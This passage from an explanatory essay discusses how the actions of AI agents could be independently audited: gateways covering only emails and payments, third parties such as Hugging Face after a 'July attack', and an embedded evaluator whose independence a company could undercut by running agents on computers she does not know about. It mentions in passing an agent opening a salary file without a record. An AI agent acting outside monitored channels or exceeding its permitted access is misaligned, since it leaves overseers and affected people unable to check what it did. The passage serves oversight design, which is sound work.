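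Gateways leave many actions uncovered. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 300 are emails and 100 are payments, a perfect email gateway and a perfect payment gateway would together cover 400. The other 600 might include opening the salary file.

An affected third party can sometimes fill such a gap. Hugging Face did so after the July attack, which it had strong reason to investigate thoroughly. But a third party can record only what reaches it, so Priya's colleague could not supply the missing entry for the salary file. A third party may also misstate the facts for its own benefit.

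The remaining candidate is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems. She could run the recording software from the beginning. The investigators of the July attack arrived afterwards and depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. She would not need to read every log, because software could make the comparison and she could examine only the mismatches. Her access would need its own controls, because it would include customers' documents and the company's trade secrets.

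Her independence is less certain. The company might pay her, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, or it might end her access after a critical report. It could also run agents on computers she does not know about. If its managers gave her a list of the company's computers, that list would be another unverified record, so she would need to check it against records they do not write, such as bills from cloud providers or the electricity supplier.

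For a small firm like Priya's, the bank and an outside email company already keep most of the payment and message records an auditor would need, and the model provider could record the agent's requests to open files. A company that builds its own models and tests them on its own computers has no such outside record-keepers by default. Unless it lets in an outside evaluator, the only independent record of what its agents did may be one held by the people or organizations they harmed.
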